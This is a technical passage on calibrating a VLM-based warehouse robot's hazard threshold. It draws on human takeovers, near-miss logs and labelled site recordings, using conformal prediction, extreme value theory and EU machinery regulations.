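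Looking too far back can instead make the software record a miss that never happened. For example, if the robot correctly ignored a shiny but dry patch a few seconds before the stop, the software may attribute the stop to that patch.

The software can avoid much of this problem by linking the correction to a place on the floor and scoring the last image from which the robot could still have stopped. If it has to use a fixed time window, the operator should measure the delay on site, since an inattentive worker may take much longer than the two seconds measured for Sirius. Spencer and colleagues found that a badly chosen window reduces their method's performance gradually, and only to about that of HG-DAgger.

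### Stops without a miss

According to *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, companies typically tell safety drivers to disengage the automation if they have any doubts. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* notes that drivers therefore often disengage it when they don't need to. The instruction is sensible for preventing crashes but produces poor labels. Some disengagements are also accidental. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla driver describes switching off Autopilot by mistake while trying to show the car that their hands were on the wheel.

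People may also take over because the robot is too cautious. A worker might get tired of watching it wait in front of a dry, shiny floor and drive it across by joystick. Here the robot has imposed a spurious constraint, but software that counts every takeover as a miss would raise q and make the robot even more hesitant.

All these cases add false reports, which push q too high. False reports on just 5% of correct judgments are enough to bring the robot to a standstill. An explanation from the worker would help separate false reports from true ones, but people who stop the robot on a vague doubt may not know whether they prevented anything.

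### Replaying what the robot would have done

After a takeover, developers of automated cars simulate what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone, which they call a counterfactual replay. Google's early figures, reported in *Google self driving car accidents driver disengagements*, included 69 takeovers that drivers judged necessary for safe operation. In simulation, 13 of them were potential crashes.

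Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. The simulator receives the recorded sensor data and the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It runs the driving software from that point to compute the path the car would have taken over the next few seconds, then checks whether this path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else on the road.

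An overlap in the replay doesn't necessarily mean a collision would have happened, because other people would have reacted to what the car did. In one of the paper's examples, the car slows for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the operator takes over and resumes the original speed. The driver behind has no reason to brake in the recording, so a replay without the takeover would show a rear-end collision if it copied that driver's path. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, including a reaction time, and checks again for contact.

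Waymo counted 47 contacts over 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with trained operators and 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Of these, 18 really happened and 29 occurred only in simulation, so a count of real contacts would have left out more than half. Over 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, but that figure covers every exit from automated mode, and only a tiny fraction of those exits had anything to do with safety.

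These counts depend on how well the simulator predicts the car's own motion and other people's reactions. Waymo's reaction models are proprietary, and for these results they produced only one response to each situation, although a slightly slower driver could turn a near miss into a collision. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. They simulated the software version that was running at the time of each takeover, because later versions had benefited from the same takeovers. A robot's replay should likewise use the VLM, prompt and threshold that were in place when the person corrected it. Waymo (2020) also uses such replays to measure aggregate performance, alongside simulations based on recorded drives.

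A warehouse would have to test whether the robot would have entered the hazardous area, instead of whether it would have made contact. Only one wet crossing in 20 makes the robot slip, so a replay that looked for slips would discard 19 out of 20 true misses and lower q. The revised replay could still remove many false reports. If the robot was about to go around the spill when the worker stopped it, the judgment was a hit. If it would have driven across, somebody has to confirm that the floor was wet, because the replay uses the same camera images as the robot. Replay also can't recover unreported misses, because it starts from a takeover.

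### Different people and changing standards

Drivers and companies differ in what they count as a doubt, and warehouse staff presumably do too. Suppose each of two shifts sees 50 real hazards, and the robot starts at its 5% target. The day worker is cautious, reporting half of all misses and falsely reporting 4% of hits as misses. The night worker reports one miss in ten and makes no false reports. With γ = 0.01, q rises by 0.0065 during the day and falls by 0.0225 at night. The net fall of 0.016 a day makes the robot less cautious, mostly because the night worker reports so few misses.

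Liu and colleagues used one operator per task in the Sirius experiments and acknowledge that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. Spencer and colleagues tested the effect of inconsistent feedback in a simulated racing game, where the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. The learner improved quickly at first, then plateaued below the level it could have reached with consistent feedback.

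One person's standard can also change with circumstances. Participants in Ebinger and colleagues' study took over more often and watched the road more in a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and money at stake. This was an appropriate response to risk, but it means reports can increase on a wet day even if the VLM's miss rate stays the same.

An operator can reduce these differences by giving staff a written rule for when to stop the robot and by estimating d and f separately for each person. Paid annotators also disagree, but an operator can give several of them the same image, whereas usually only one worker sees the robot approach a particular puddle.

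### Fewer interventions, fewer labels

The robot receives fewer corrections as it improves. The warning system in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* needs at least 19 stops to reach a 5% target. If the robot misses five hazards a day and people report one in five, collecting 19 stops takes 19 days. If the robot improves to one miss a day, it takes 95 days at the same reporting rate, and the signs and lighting may have changed by then.

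In the Sirius experiments, interventions became rarer with each round of retraining. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared Sirius with ARMADA, a system that lets several robots work without constant supervision. ARMADA's failure detector compares each run with successful human demonstrations and calls a person if the difference becomes too large. After two rounds of retraining, the share of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 points with Sirius, although ARMADA had needed more help at the start.

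Calling people only when an alarm goes off saves a lot of work, but it limits which errors they can correct. In a mug-hanging task, ARMADA's detector caught about 78% of failures, so roughly one failed run in five produced no call. The researchers still knew about these runs because the mug wasn't on its holder when time ran out, and their software can use known failures to adjust the alarm threshold. But when a robot drives over a puddle that its VLM never listed, no alarm goes off and the run usually ends without a visible failure.

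Sirius-Fleet, described in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), sounds an alarm when the predicted scene looks too different from earlier data, and it uses the amount of human intervention to set the threshold. The threshold is a percentile of the differences measured on validation data, and it rises with the share of time that the robot works on its own. With the paper's constants, it is at about the 92nd percentile when the robot is in control half of the time and the 94th when it is in control 90% of the time. A second alarm learns from the moments before recent takeovers, which the software labels as failures.

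This saves effort if interventions fall because the robot has improved. If they fall because the supervisor is tired, the software relaxes the alarm anyway, calls the supervisor less often and records even fewer interventions. The same would happen if a warehouse lowered q whenever stops became rarer.

Sirius-Fleet reports separate evidence that its robots improved. When they ran without human help, their success rates had risen by 13% in simulation and 45% on real hardware. The alarms' agreement with a person who watched the whole run still ranged from 45% for turning off a tap to 99% for placing a coffee mug. Only five operators took part, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a larger workforce would behave.

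A warehouse that relies on reports has no such evidence. Suppose reports drop from two a day to one. The robot may have gone from ten misses a day to five while staff kept reporting one in five, or it may still miss ten while staff now report one in ten. Reports can also increase while the robot improves, for instance if the operator sends it into a harder part of the building or trains staff to step in sooner. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs an estimate of d from the same weeks, or a count of misses that doesn't depend on someone deciding to step in.

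## Near-miss logs as evidence of missed hazards

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm and didn't, such as a hard stop half a metre from a forklift. A robot's sensors can record these events automatically, so the count doesn't drop when staff get tired of reporting. But sensors detect contact, force and distance, while updating the threshold requires knowing whether the VLM misjudged a hazard.

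### What a robot can log without a person

Some triggers need contact or a loss of grip. A bumper closes a switch when it touches something, an accelerometer registers a jolt or a tilt, and the wheels have slipped if they turn further than the robot moves. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, 2025) lists bumpers and proximity sensors among the detection devices for robots on construction sites.

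Other triggers don't require contact. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) records the smallest gap between the robot and an obstacle, the speed at first contact, and the robot's speed divided by its distance from the obstacle. This ratio distinguishes a robot that passes a chair slowly from one that passes it quickly with the same gap.

Time to collision is the time until two bodies would touch if both kept their current speed and direction. *TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler version for a robot that follows a person, dividing the distance to the person by the robot's forward speed. The result is undefined when the robot stands still, so this measure wouldn't detect a forklift driving toward a parked robot.

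The same paper gives some evidence that closest approach is informative. With a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the smallest distance to the person had a median of 0.455 metres in runs that ended in a collision and 1.085 metres in the others. The median for collisions is above zero, presumably because the software doesn't measure from surface to surface. An engineer has to find out which reading corresponds to contact before using such a log to predict collisions.

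A fixed distance is also a poor trigger because braking conditions change. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) subtracts the separation the robot currently needs from the separation it has. In its worked example, the robot needs about 1.90 metres. Weaker braking adds 0.70 metres, 60 milliseconds of extra reaction time adds 0.16, and extra sensing error adds 0.10, raising the requirement to 2.86. A person two metres away is just far enough in the first case and 0.86 metres too close in the second, but a log of raw distances would show two metres in both.

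For a robot that relies on a VLM, the most useful trigger may be a late activation of a separate geometric safety layer. Many mobile robots carry a laser scanner that works independently of the VLM and initiates a protective stop when a solid object enters a zone around the robot. If the scanner stops the robot for a forklift that had been in view for the previous five metres of travel, something went wrong earlier, possibly the VLM's judgment.

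### From an event to a calibration label

Suppose the delivery robot's wheels slip near the loading dock at 14:02, and a jolt and a protective stop follow within two seconds. The software first merges these three triggers into one event. It also has to count a three-second contact once, even if the robot logs it at every control step.

Next, the software looks for the judgment that should have prevented the event. As with a human correction, this is the judgment made from the last image taken while the robot still had room to stop. A spill stays where it is, so the software can search by place. A forklift moves, so the software has to follow its track back to where it was when the robot took that image.

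Someone then has to confirm whether each logged event involved a hazard, because an expansion joint in the floor can jolt the robot and a loose sheet of plastic film can set off the scanner. Looking at the images from a few dozen events a month is manageable, but inspecting every place the robot crossed usually isn't.

The log can then show which component failed.

| What the log shows | What failed | How to treat it |
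|---|---|---|
| The hazard was visible, but not among the VLM's candidates | The VLM left it out | Record a miss with a score of 1, and work on the prompt or model instead of raising q |
| The hazard was a candidate with a score above q | The VLM underrated it | Record a miss with its score |
| The score was at or below q, but the constraint was in the wrong place | Segmentation or depth measurement | Record a hit and repair the perception software |
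| The constraint was in the right place, but the robot entered the area | The safety filter or the brakes | Record a hit and repair the control system |
| The hazard came into view too late for the robot to stop | Sensor coverage, or speed at a blind corner | Leave it out of the calibration data |
| There was no hazard | The trigger | Record a false trigger |

If the log shows that the robot had already imposed a constraint for the spill at the loading dock, the slip is evidence of a problem with the segmentation model or the brakes, and raising q would not prevent another slip.

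The stored record needs the same fields as a human correction, plus the trigger, its threshold, and the component that failed. A confirmed miss is good evidence about one judgment, but an uneventful crossing is not evidence that the robot judged the hazard correctly, because most wet patches don't make it slip.

### Estimating collisions from near misses

Operators can also use near misses to estimate how often the robot will hit something. A warehouse may go years without a serious collision, so its operator can't measure the rate directly. Road safety researchers have the same problem at individual junctions and use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations.

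*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with using extreme value theory to link crashes to near misses in 2006. They estimated right-angle crashes at urban intersections from the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. Older methods multiplied the number of near misses by a fixed conversion factor, whereas extreme value theory uses how close each near miss came to a crash and doesn't need accident records.

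*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two ways to select extreme events. The block maxima approach divides the data into equal periods and keeps only the most extreme event from each, such as the closest call of each day. The peaks-over-threshold approach keeps every event beyond a set limit, so it can keep several close calls from the same day.

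For the second version, let X be the time to collision with a minus sign, so that −1.5 means 1.5 seconds remain and 0 means contact. For events beyond a limit u, the theory gives

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ determines how quickly events become rarer beyond the limit, and the shape ξ determines how long the tail is. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ). Setting x = 0 gives the probability that an event beyond the limit is a collision. The expected number of collisions is that probability times the number of events, scaled up to the period of interest.

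Suppose the warehouse robot logs 100 events a month with less than 1.5 seconds to collision, and the fitted scale is 0.3 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Chance that an event is a collision | Expected collisions per month |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.7 |

With 100 events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data are hardly enough to distinguish these rows. Although errors in the fitted scale partly offset errors in the shape, an approximate 95% interval around the estimate for ξ = 0 still runs from about 0.1 to 4 collisions a month. A year of data would narrow it considerably if the site and the software stayed the same throughout.

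Researchers apply the method widely to road traffic. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites work in which the method predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models did. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study by Anis and colleagues that used automated vehicles' perception data to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. According to the review, the output is a risk estimate that a controller cannot use as a constraint.

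The same limit applies to the threshold q. An operator could use an estimate of 0.67 collisions a month to decide which corner needs a mirror or a lower speed limit, but the estimate doesn't show how many of the near misses came from the VLM. The method also needs a measure that shrinks continuously as an accident gets closer, such as the distance to a forklift. An aisle closed off with cones has no such measure, because the robot can be in the middle of it without touching anything.

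### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* states that the extrapolation assumes the process is smooth enough to predict levels nobody has observed. This means collisions have to be extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. Safety engineers have argued about this for decades. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many people running safety programmes inferred that fewer small events would mean fewer serious ones.

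The argument for using near-miss logs as evidence of missed hazards is that near misses get past the same defences as accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes the widely used "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. In a near miss, most of the holes line up but the last layer prevents the accident. Airlines and hospitals investigate hundreds or thousands of minor incidents and near misses each year for this reason.

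Heinrich's fixed ratio is harder to defend. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey of US reports on surgical robots with 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, or roughly 56 to 10 to 1. They also searched a US database of industrial accidents for the word "robot" and found 43 cases, 29 of them fatal, so there were about twice as many deaths as non-fatal injuries. The ratio depends heavily on which events people have to report, so an operator can't use one industry's ratio to estimate accidents from another's near misses.

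A more serious objection comes from a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and manipulators, also cited by Winfield and colleagues. Only about 20% happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many happened while people were troubleshooting a disturbance. Even a large near-miss log from normal driving would contain few situations like these.

The safety filter creates a similar gap. If it brakes whenever a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, most of the logged events are successful stops, and a curve fitted to them mainly describes how the robot brakes. The collisions may come from cases where the filter never acts, for example because a forklift's raised forks are above the laser's scanning plane. These cases can be absent from the log until the first collision.

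Near misses are most plausibly evidence about accidents with the same mechanism. Close calls with forklifts at blind corners are reasonable evidence about forklift collisions there, but very weak evidence about chemical spills. An operator should therefore group events by hazard and by failed component before extrapolating, although having fewer events in each group makes the estimates even less precise.

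### Biases in the log and their direction

Many contextual hazards leave no physical trace, so they trip no sensor. If the software treats uneventful crossings as hits, the missing events make q too low. If the operator calibrates only on confirmed events, most of the data will be about forklifts, racks and slippery floors. The resulting threshold will be too low for signs and cones if those are harder for the VLM, and too high if they are easier. Calibrating separately for each type of hazard helps only for the types that appear in the log.

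The trigger level determines how many events there are. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes a way to measure this effect for a fixed robot arm. A camera records how people move around the arm, and software replays the recorded paths against protective zones of different sizes. For each zone, the software counts the stops that would have occurred, separately for people working with the arm and for passers-by. Every replay uses the same recorded paths, so any difference in the count comes from the size of the zone.

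A sensitive trigger fills the log with harmless events, which pushes q too high if the software counts them as misses. A strict one logs too few events and can push q too low. The paper chooses the zone that minimises the time lost to stops and slow running, which is reasonable for productivity but doesn't make the number of stops a measure of safety. If a warehouse stores the robot's recorded paths as well as its stops, it could replay them as the paper does and recount last year's events at this year's trigger level. It would then be less likely to mistake a new setting for a change in the robot.

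The safety filter usually makes misses harder to see. If the VLM fails to list a pallet truck, the robot may still go around it because the depth camera detects a solid obstacle, and no event occurs. Software that counts this as a hit will lower q. An abrupt filter can also cause jolts that look like near misses and raise q, but this effect is probably smaller. Logging the planned command next to the one the filter sent would let the operator count large corrections even when the robot stayed well clear.

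Exposure is how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong. Belzile and colleagues treat its frequency and duration as one of four components of risk, alongside severity, probability and the possibility of avoiding harm. A list of events leaves out exposure, which a risk assessment done before deployment includes. Suppose the robot has eight near misses in a week when it drives 40 kilometres, then four in a week when it drives 20. The rate is one per five kilometres in both weeks, but an operator who sees only the events will conclude that the robot has improved and may lower q. If the robot then has a busier week at the same rate, the operator will conclude that it has got worse and may raise q.

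A denominator turns a count of reports into a rate. The 10,624 surgical robot reports came from more than 1.75 million procedures, so there were at most about six reports per 1,000 procedures. For a delivery robot, the denominator could be hours, distance or encounters with people, all of which are easy to log. The number of real hazards it passed would be a better denominator, but its log doesn't contain that number.

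Written reports have even larger gaps. The US database search that Winfield and colleagues describe covered accidents since 1984 and found 29 deaths. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Even if all 29 fell within those years, the search would have found only 48% of the deaths. Some of the missing deaths may be in the database without the word "robot", so this comparison measures how complete the searchable record is, not how many employers failed to report.

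Organisations have more reason to record deaths than any other event, so reports of slips without injury are presumably much less complete. If the threshold update uses written reports, the missing ones make q too low.

Fear of blame is one likely reason people don't report near misses, and safety-critical industries try to reduce that fear. According to Winfield and colleagues, safety teams in these industries usually work separately from line management and don't pass what they learn to disciplinary procedures. If a warehouse uses near-miss reports to assess its staff, they will probably file fewer reports, which would make the robot less cautious.

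### Records required by law and standards

The main European law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and sets two logging requirements for control systems.

One concerns a log of data generated "in relation to an intervention" and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine's sale. The machine must be able to keep this log for five years after each upload. "Intervention" probably means a change to the machine's hardware or software, not a worker pressing the stop button, because the regulation uses the word that way in its rules on protection against corruption. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* also reports that the official guidance covers the log in its cybersecurity chapter, which an expert group approved on 5 November 2026.

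The other duty covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying levels of autonomy. They must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. If the VLM and the threshold perform a safety function, the data would presumably include the candidate hazards, their scores and q, which is most of what an operator needs to trace an event back to a judgment.

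Both records are only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Neither duty requires a list of near misses, and an operator who wants calibration data would be safer keeping a separate log.

Manufacturers tried to delay part of this. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the five-year log lacked clear requirements and harmonised standards. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the industry groups wanted a delay until 11 December 2027. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the date for the regulation.

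By then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had changed how the rules for AI in machinery fit together. Under Articles 2 and 3, the Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. That legislation must reflect several of the AI Act's provisions, including those on automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. How much these provisions help with calibration will depend on the details. For example, a missed puddle that harms nobody is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

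The Machinery Regulation also affects the threshold update. It prohibits changes to settings, by the machine or its operators, that could lead to hazardous situations, and it requires the risk assessment to establish the limits of safety functions. An update that lowers q because nobody reported any misses is hard to reconcile with these requirements. The manufacturer could set a minimum for q in the risk assessment and prevent the update from lowering q below it. If the error reports are accurate, ignoring downward steps at the minimum can't push the long-run miss rate above its target, though it may make the robot more cautious than necessary. It is unclear how regulators will treat such designs, because in October 2026 the guidance on AI safety functions still lacked full approval.

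EU Member States must also report known accidents and serious "close calls" to help the European Commission decide which kinds of machinery need stricter assessment. CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* says that nine Member States had not yet supplied their accident data. The data cover whole categories of machines, so they would be of little use for calibrating one robot.

Technical standards concentrate on detecting people. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) list ISO 10218-2:2025 for industrial robots and ISO 3691-4:2023 for driverless industrial trucks among current standards. The truck standard describes two dark cylinders for testing detection, one representing a standing person and one a person lying down. A robot could detect both reliably and still fail to recognise a wet-floor sign. Memmesheimer and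 colleagues also point out that such standards assume healthy adult workers who have been told about the risks, which may not hold in a library or a park.

Winfield and colleagues argue that accidents involving robots that work among people should be investigated as rigorously as aviation accidents. They propose an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder, to help investigators establish what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. For a robot with a VLM, a recording of movements and sensor readings could show what happened but often not why. The recorder would also need to store the VLM's judgments and the threshold in force, for uneventful trips as well as for accidents.

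## Calibration data collected at the robot's own site

Instead of waiting for a human correction or a near miss, an operator can record the site and ask people to mark the hazards in the recording. They mark hazards whether or not the VLM recognised them, so the data include hits as well as misses.

It is hard to predict whether a threshold the manufacturer calibrated elsewhere will work at the robot's site. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on systems that recognise human actions, with a separate threshold for each class and a coverage target of 90%. When the camera's viewpoint changed, coverage was 93% on average and 88% for the worst class. When the dataset and sensor changed, coverage fell to 49% on average and close to zero for the worst class.

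### From a tour to a threshold

One person drives the robot through the warehouse by remote control while it records images, depth and position. A second person marks every real hazard along the route. Software runs the VLM on the recorded images, with the same prompt and model version the robot will use, and matches the VLM's candidates to the marked hazards by location. The operator then applies the split conformal rule to the hazards' scores.

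Unlisted hazards score 1, and a few of them can make the result useless. With 99 hazards and α = 5%, q is the fifth-highest score, so five unlisted hazards raise it to 1 and the robot stands still. With 19 hazards, q is the highest score, so one unlisted hazard is enough. If a VLM leaves out 2% of hazards, this would happen in about a third of 19-hazard tours. In CORE's tests, Gemma 3 27B got 15% of the unsafe predicates wrong. If those errors were all omissions, no usable threshold could reach a 5% miss rate, and the engineer would first have to improve the model or the prompt.

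### How many hazards are enough

The rule gives a finite threshold only if the position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, is at most n. This requires at least 1/α − 1 hazards, which is 19 for a 5% miss rate and 99 for 1%.

With 19 hazards, coverage averages 95% over all the sets the operator might have collected. An operator usually has only one set, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) warns that coverage can vary widely around this average when the sets are small. If the scores are independent draws without ties, the true coverage of a threshold set at the kth smallest of n scores follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

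With 19 hazards, true coverage follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution across calibration sets. True coverage is below c only if all 19 hazards come from the lowest-scoring share c of all hazards, which has probability c¹⁹. Setting c¹⁹ = 0.05 gives c = 0.854, so one set in 20 has true coverage below about 85%, a miss rate roughly three times the target. About 38% of sets have true coverage below 95%.

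*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the same distribution in reverse. The operator chooses a target miss rate and a confidence level, and the method finds the lowest threshold position that meets the target with that confidence, separately for each class. The table shows the results for a 5% target miss rate.

| Labelled hazards | Position of q under the ordinary rule | Coverage that one set in 20 falls below | Position of q for 95% confidence |
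|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th | 85.4% | none |
| 59 | 57th | 89.7% | 59th |
| 99 | 95th | 91.0% | 98th |
| 499 | 475th | 93.3% | 483rd |

With fewer than 59 hazards, even the highest score doesn't give 95% confidence. For a 1% miss rate, the minimum is 299 hazards. The extra confidence also requires a higher q, which adds spurious constraints after the tour.

Zwart recommends checking the threshold on a second labelled set that wasn't used to choose it. If the robot misses 5 of 100 hazards in that set, a 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. This interval is valid only for a threshold fixed in advance, so an operator who tries ten thresholds on the second set and keeps the one that looks best can't use it.

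### What uneventful runs can and can't supply

Real hazards are the hardest data to collect. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) makes this point about a robot warning system whose guarantee, like the one here, limits the share of dangerous situations that occur without an alert. Uneventful driving is very easy to record, so it is tempting to calibrate on that instead.

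In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) calibrated a failure alarm for a two-armed robot that handles cables in data centres. Their model learns from normal runs to predict what the robot's cameras will see next, and they use its uncertainty as the nonconformity score. They set the alarm threshold using only normal runs, with a guarantee that at most a share α of normal runs will trigger the alarm. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so they had to measure detection separately on recorded failures.

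In the warehouse, an operator could choose q so that the robot imposes a constraint on at most 5% of harmless places. At that threshold, the robot might miss 2% of real hazards or 60%, and the operator could not tell which from any amount of harmless footage. The operator can still use that footage to estimate how often a threshold would constrain the robot unnecessarily. If the labelled hazards require q = 0.82, for example, the operator can count the dry aisles the robot would refuse to enter.

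### A thousand frames of one corridor

A robot that records ten images a second collects 1,000 images in under two minutes. If they show ten spills in one corridor, the operator has only ten hazards, too few for a finite threshold at 5%. Sorting all 1,000 scores would still produce a threshold, which would look well supported even though it rested on ten hazards.

Images of the same spill are correlated, like CORE's repeated looks at a sign. Suppose there are 100 images of each spill, and the hit-or-miss results for two images of the same spill have a correlation of 0.8. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives

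1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.8) ≈ 12

so the 1,000 images contain about as much information on the miss rate as 12 independent ones. The Beta distribution doesn't apply to such data either. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, dependence among the calibration cases changes the distribution of the coverage itself.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem in *Perceive With Confidence* by taking one score from each environment. Their four-legged robot uses a pretrained model to draw boxes around obstacles, and calibration determines how much to enlarge the boxes. They simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs each and ran the model from 2,000 positions per room. A room's score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes enclose all visible chairs from every position. The calibration set therefore has 400 scores, drawn from about 800,000 views.

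Taking the worst position also keeps the score valid whichever route the robot takes, because the score then covers all positions. A tour records the views along the driver's route, but the robot later chooses its own, which depends on the threshold. Enlarging the boxes makes the robot swing wider around a chair and see it from angles that may be missing from the calibration data.

With a permitted failure rate of 15%, the room-level method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres on each side, while a version that averaged over positions as well as rooms enlarged them by only 0.02 metres. Dixit and colleagues tested both on the real robot in 30 furniture layouts. The robot avoided collisions in 90% of trials with the room-level method. With the other version, it mistook part of an obstacle for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Thirty trials are too few to confirm that the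 room-level method meets its 85% target, since 27 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 73% to 98%, but the difference between the two versions is clear.

Enlarging every box by 0.73 metres could easily block a room. The robot still gets through because it treats a spot as occupied only if it has marked that spot as occupied in every view so far.

For a warehouse, the equivalent is one score per hazard, from the worst approach. The software scores each approach by its best image, as it would for a human correction, and then keeps the highest score across all the routes the robot might take. In practice, the driver would have to approach each spill from several directions.

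Even then, ten spills from the same leaking pipe are not ten independent hazards. The running example has 100 real hazards a day, so one day's tour could supply 99 scores, but they would all share that day's weather, stock and cleaning crew. Choosing one hazard at random each day would make the scores closer to independent, but collecting 99 would take more than three months. The right sampling unit also depends on where the threshold will apply. A guarantee for buildings the robot has never seen needs a sample of buildings, with at least 19 for a 5% target.

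The same labels can't both improve the model and calibrate it. Dixit and colleagues used some of their 400 rooms to train the obstacle detector further and the rest for calibration. An even split worked best: the enlargement was 0.64 metres, and the robot reached its goal in 94% of test rooms. With 300 rooms for training and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 metres and the robot reached its goal in 76%. An engineer who looks at missed hazards and then rewrites the VLM's prompt has also used those hazards for training, so they need others to set q.

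### Borrowing data from places that look alike

If one site has too few hazards for calibration, similar sites might supply enough. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) presents OCULAR, a method that uses data from similar sites to calibrate a different quantity, the error in predicting a robot's own movement. For example, a robot on ice slides further than its motion model predicts, and OCULAR uses camera images to work out where that is likely.

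The method turns each image into a flat map of the ground ahead, labelled by surface. A neural network compresses the map to a few numbers. A decision tree uses these numbers, the robot's speed and its command to sort situations into groups with similar prediction errors. Conformal calibration then gives each group its own threshold, using data separate from those that defined the groups. In a new building, the robot uses the ground ahead to find the matching group and applies that group's threshold.

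This requires movements in the new building to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Surfaces that look the same must also behave the same at every site. Ice, for example, must be equally slippery at all of them.

Marques and Berenson tested OCULAR on four simulated maps with normal and slippery floors. For each map, they calibrated on the other three, with a coverage target of 90%.

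| Method | Calibration data from the test map | Coverage on normal floor | Coverage on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all situations | Yes | 100% | 62–72% |
| OCULAR without camera images | No | 100% | 89–91% |
| OCULAR | No | 91% | 91–94% |

Robots that planned with OCULAR reached all their goals without a collision in all 30 runs on every map. Robots that used the single threshold never did, because the uncertainty was so large that every plan seemed to end in a collision. All the tests were simulations with perfect surface labels. Marques and Berenson also report that some settings of the network and the tree produce poor groups and too little coverage.

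A version for hazards could group faint puddles on glossy concrete from several warehouses and give them a common threshold. This would assume that the VLM underrates such puddles equally at every site, which is plausible for spills but less so for hazards that depend on local custom. A row of cones, for example, may close an aisle in one warehouse and mark a parking space for pallets in another. Grouping by appearance also fails for a puddle so faint that it looks like dry floor, because the method would group it with dry floor.

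Getting enough labeled data is another obstacle. OCULAR had between 176,000 and 242,000 recorded movements per test, and the robot could label each one by measuring where it ended up. Hazards need a person to label them, and every group needs at least 19 labeled hazards for a 5% target.

### Finding where an old model is unreliable

A small labelled set can also show where the existing model tends to be wrong. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) leave the existing model unchanged and train a second, simpler model to predict whether the existing model's answer is right. They call the second model an audit model, but it is unrelated to checking randomly chosen judgments during operation.

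The method uses some of the new labels to train the audit model and the rest to calibrate the threshold. The audit model can use the original input as well as signs of uncertainty in the old model's output. For a yes-or-no question, its estimate replaces the old model's confidence. Suppose the VLM outputs "no hazard" with 95% confidence for a glossy floor at night, but the audit model estimates that such answers are right only 70% of the time. The probability of a hazard rises from 5% to 30%, and the score for "hazard" falls from 0.95 to 0.70. That is below a threshold of q = 0.80, so the robot would now go around. A second version keeps the old scores but calibrates separately for answers that the audit model rates as reliable and those it doesn't.

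One test used tissue images that may contain tumours. The old model was trained on images from one hospital, and 10% of the new images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, every method reached the 90% coverage target on average. Ordinary calibration fell well short of it on the images where the old model was often wrong. The audited versions covered these images better without producing much larger prediction sets. Retraining the whole model produced larger sets for both easy and hard images.

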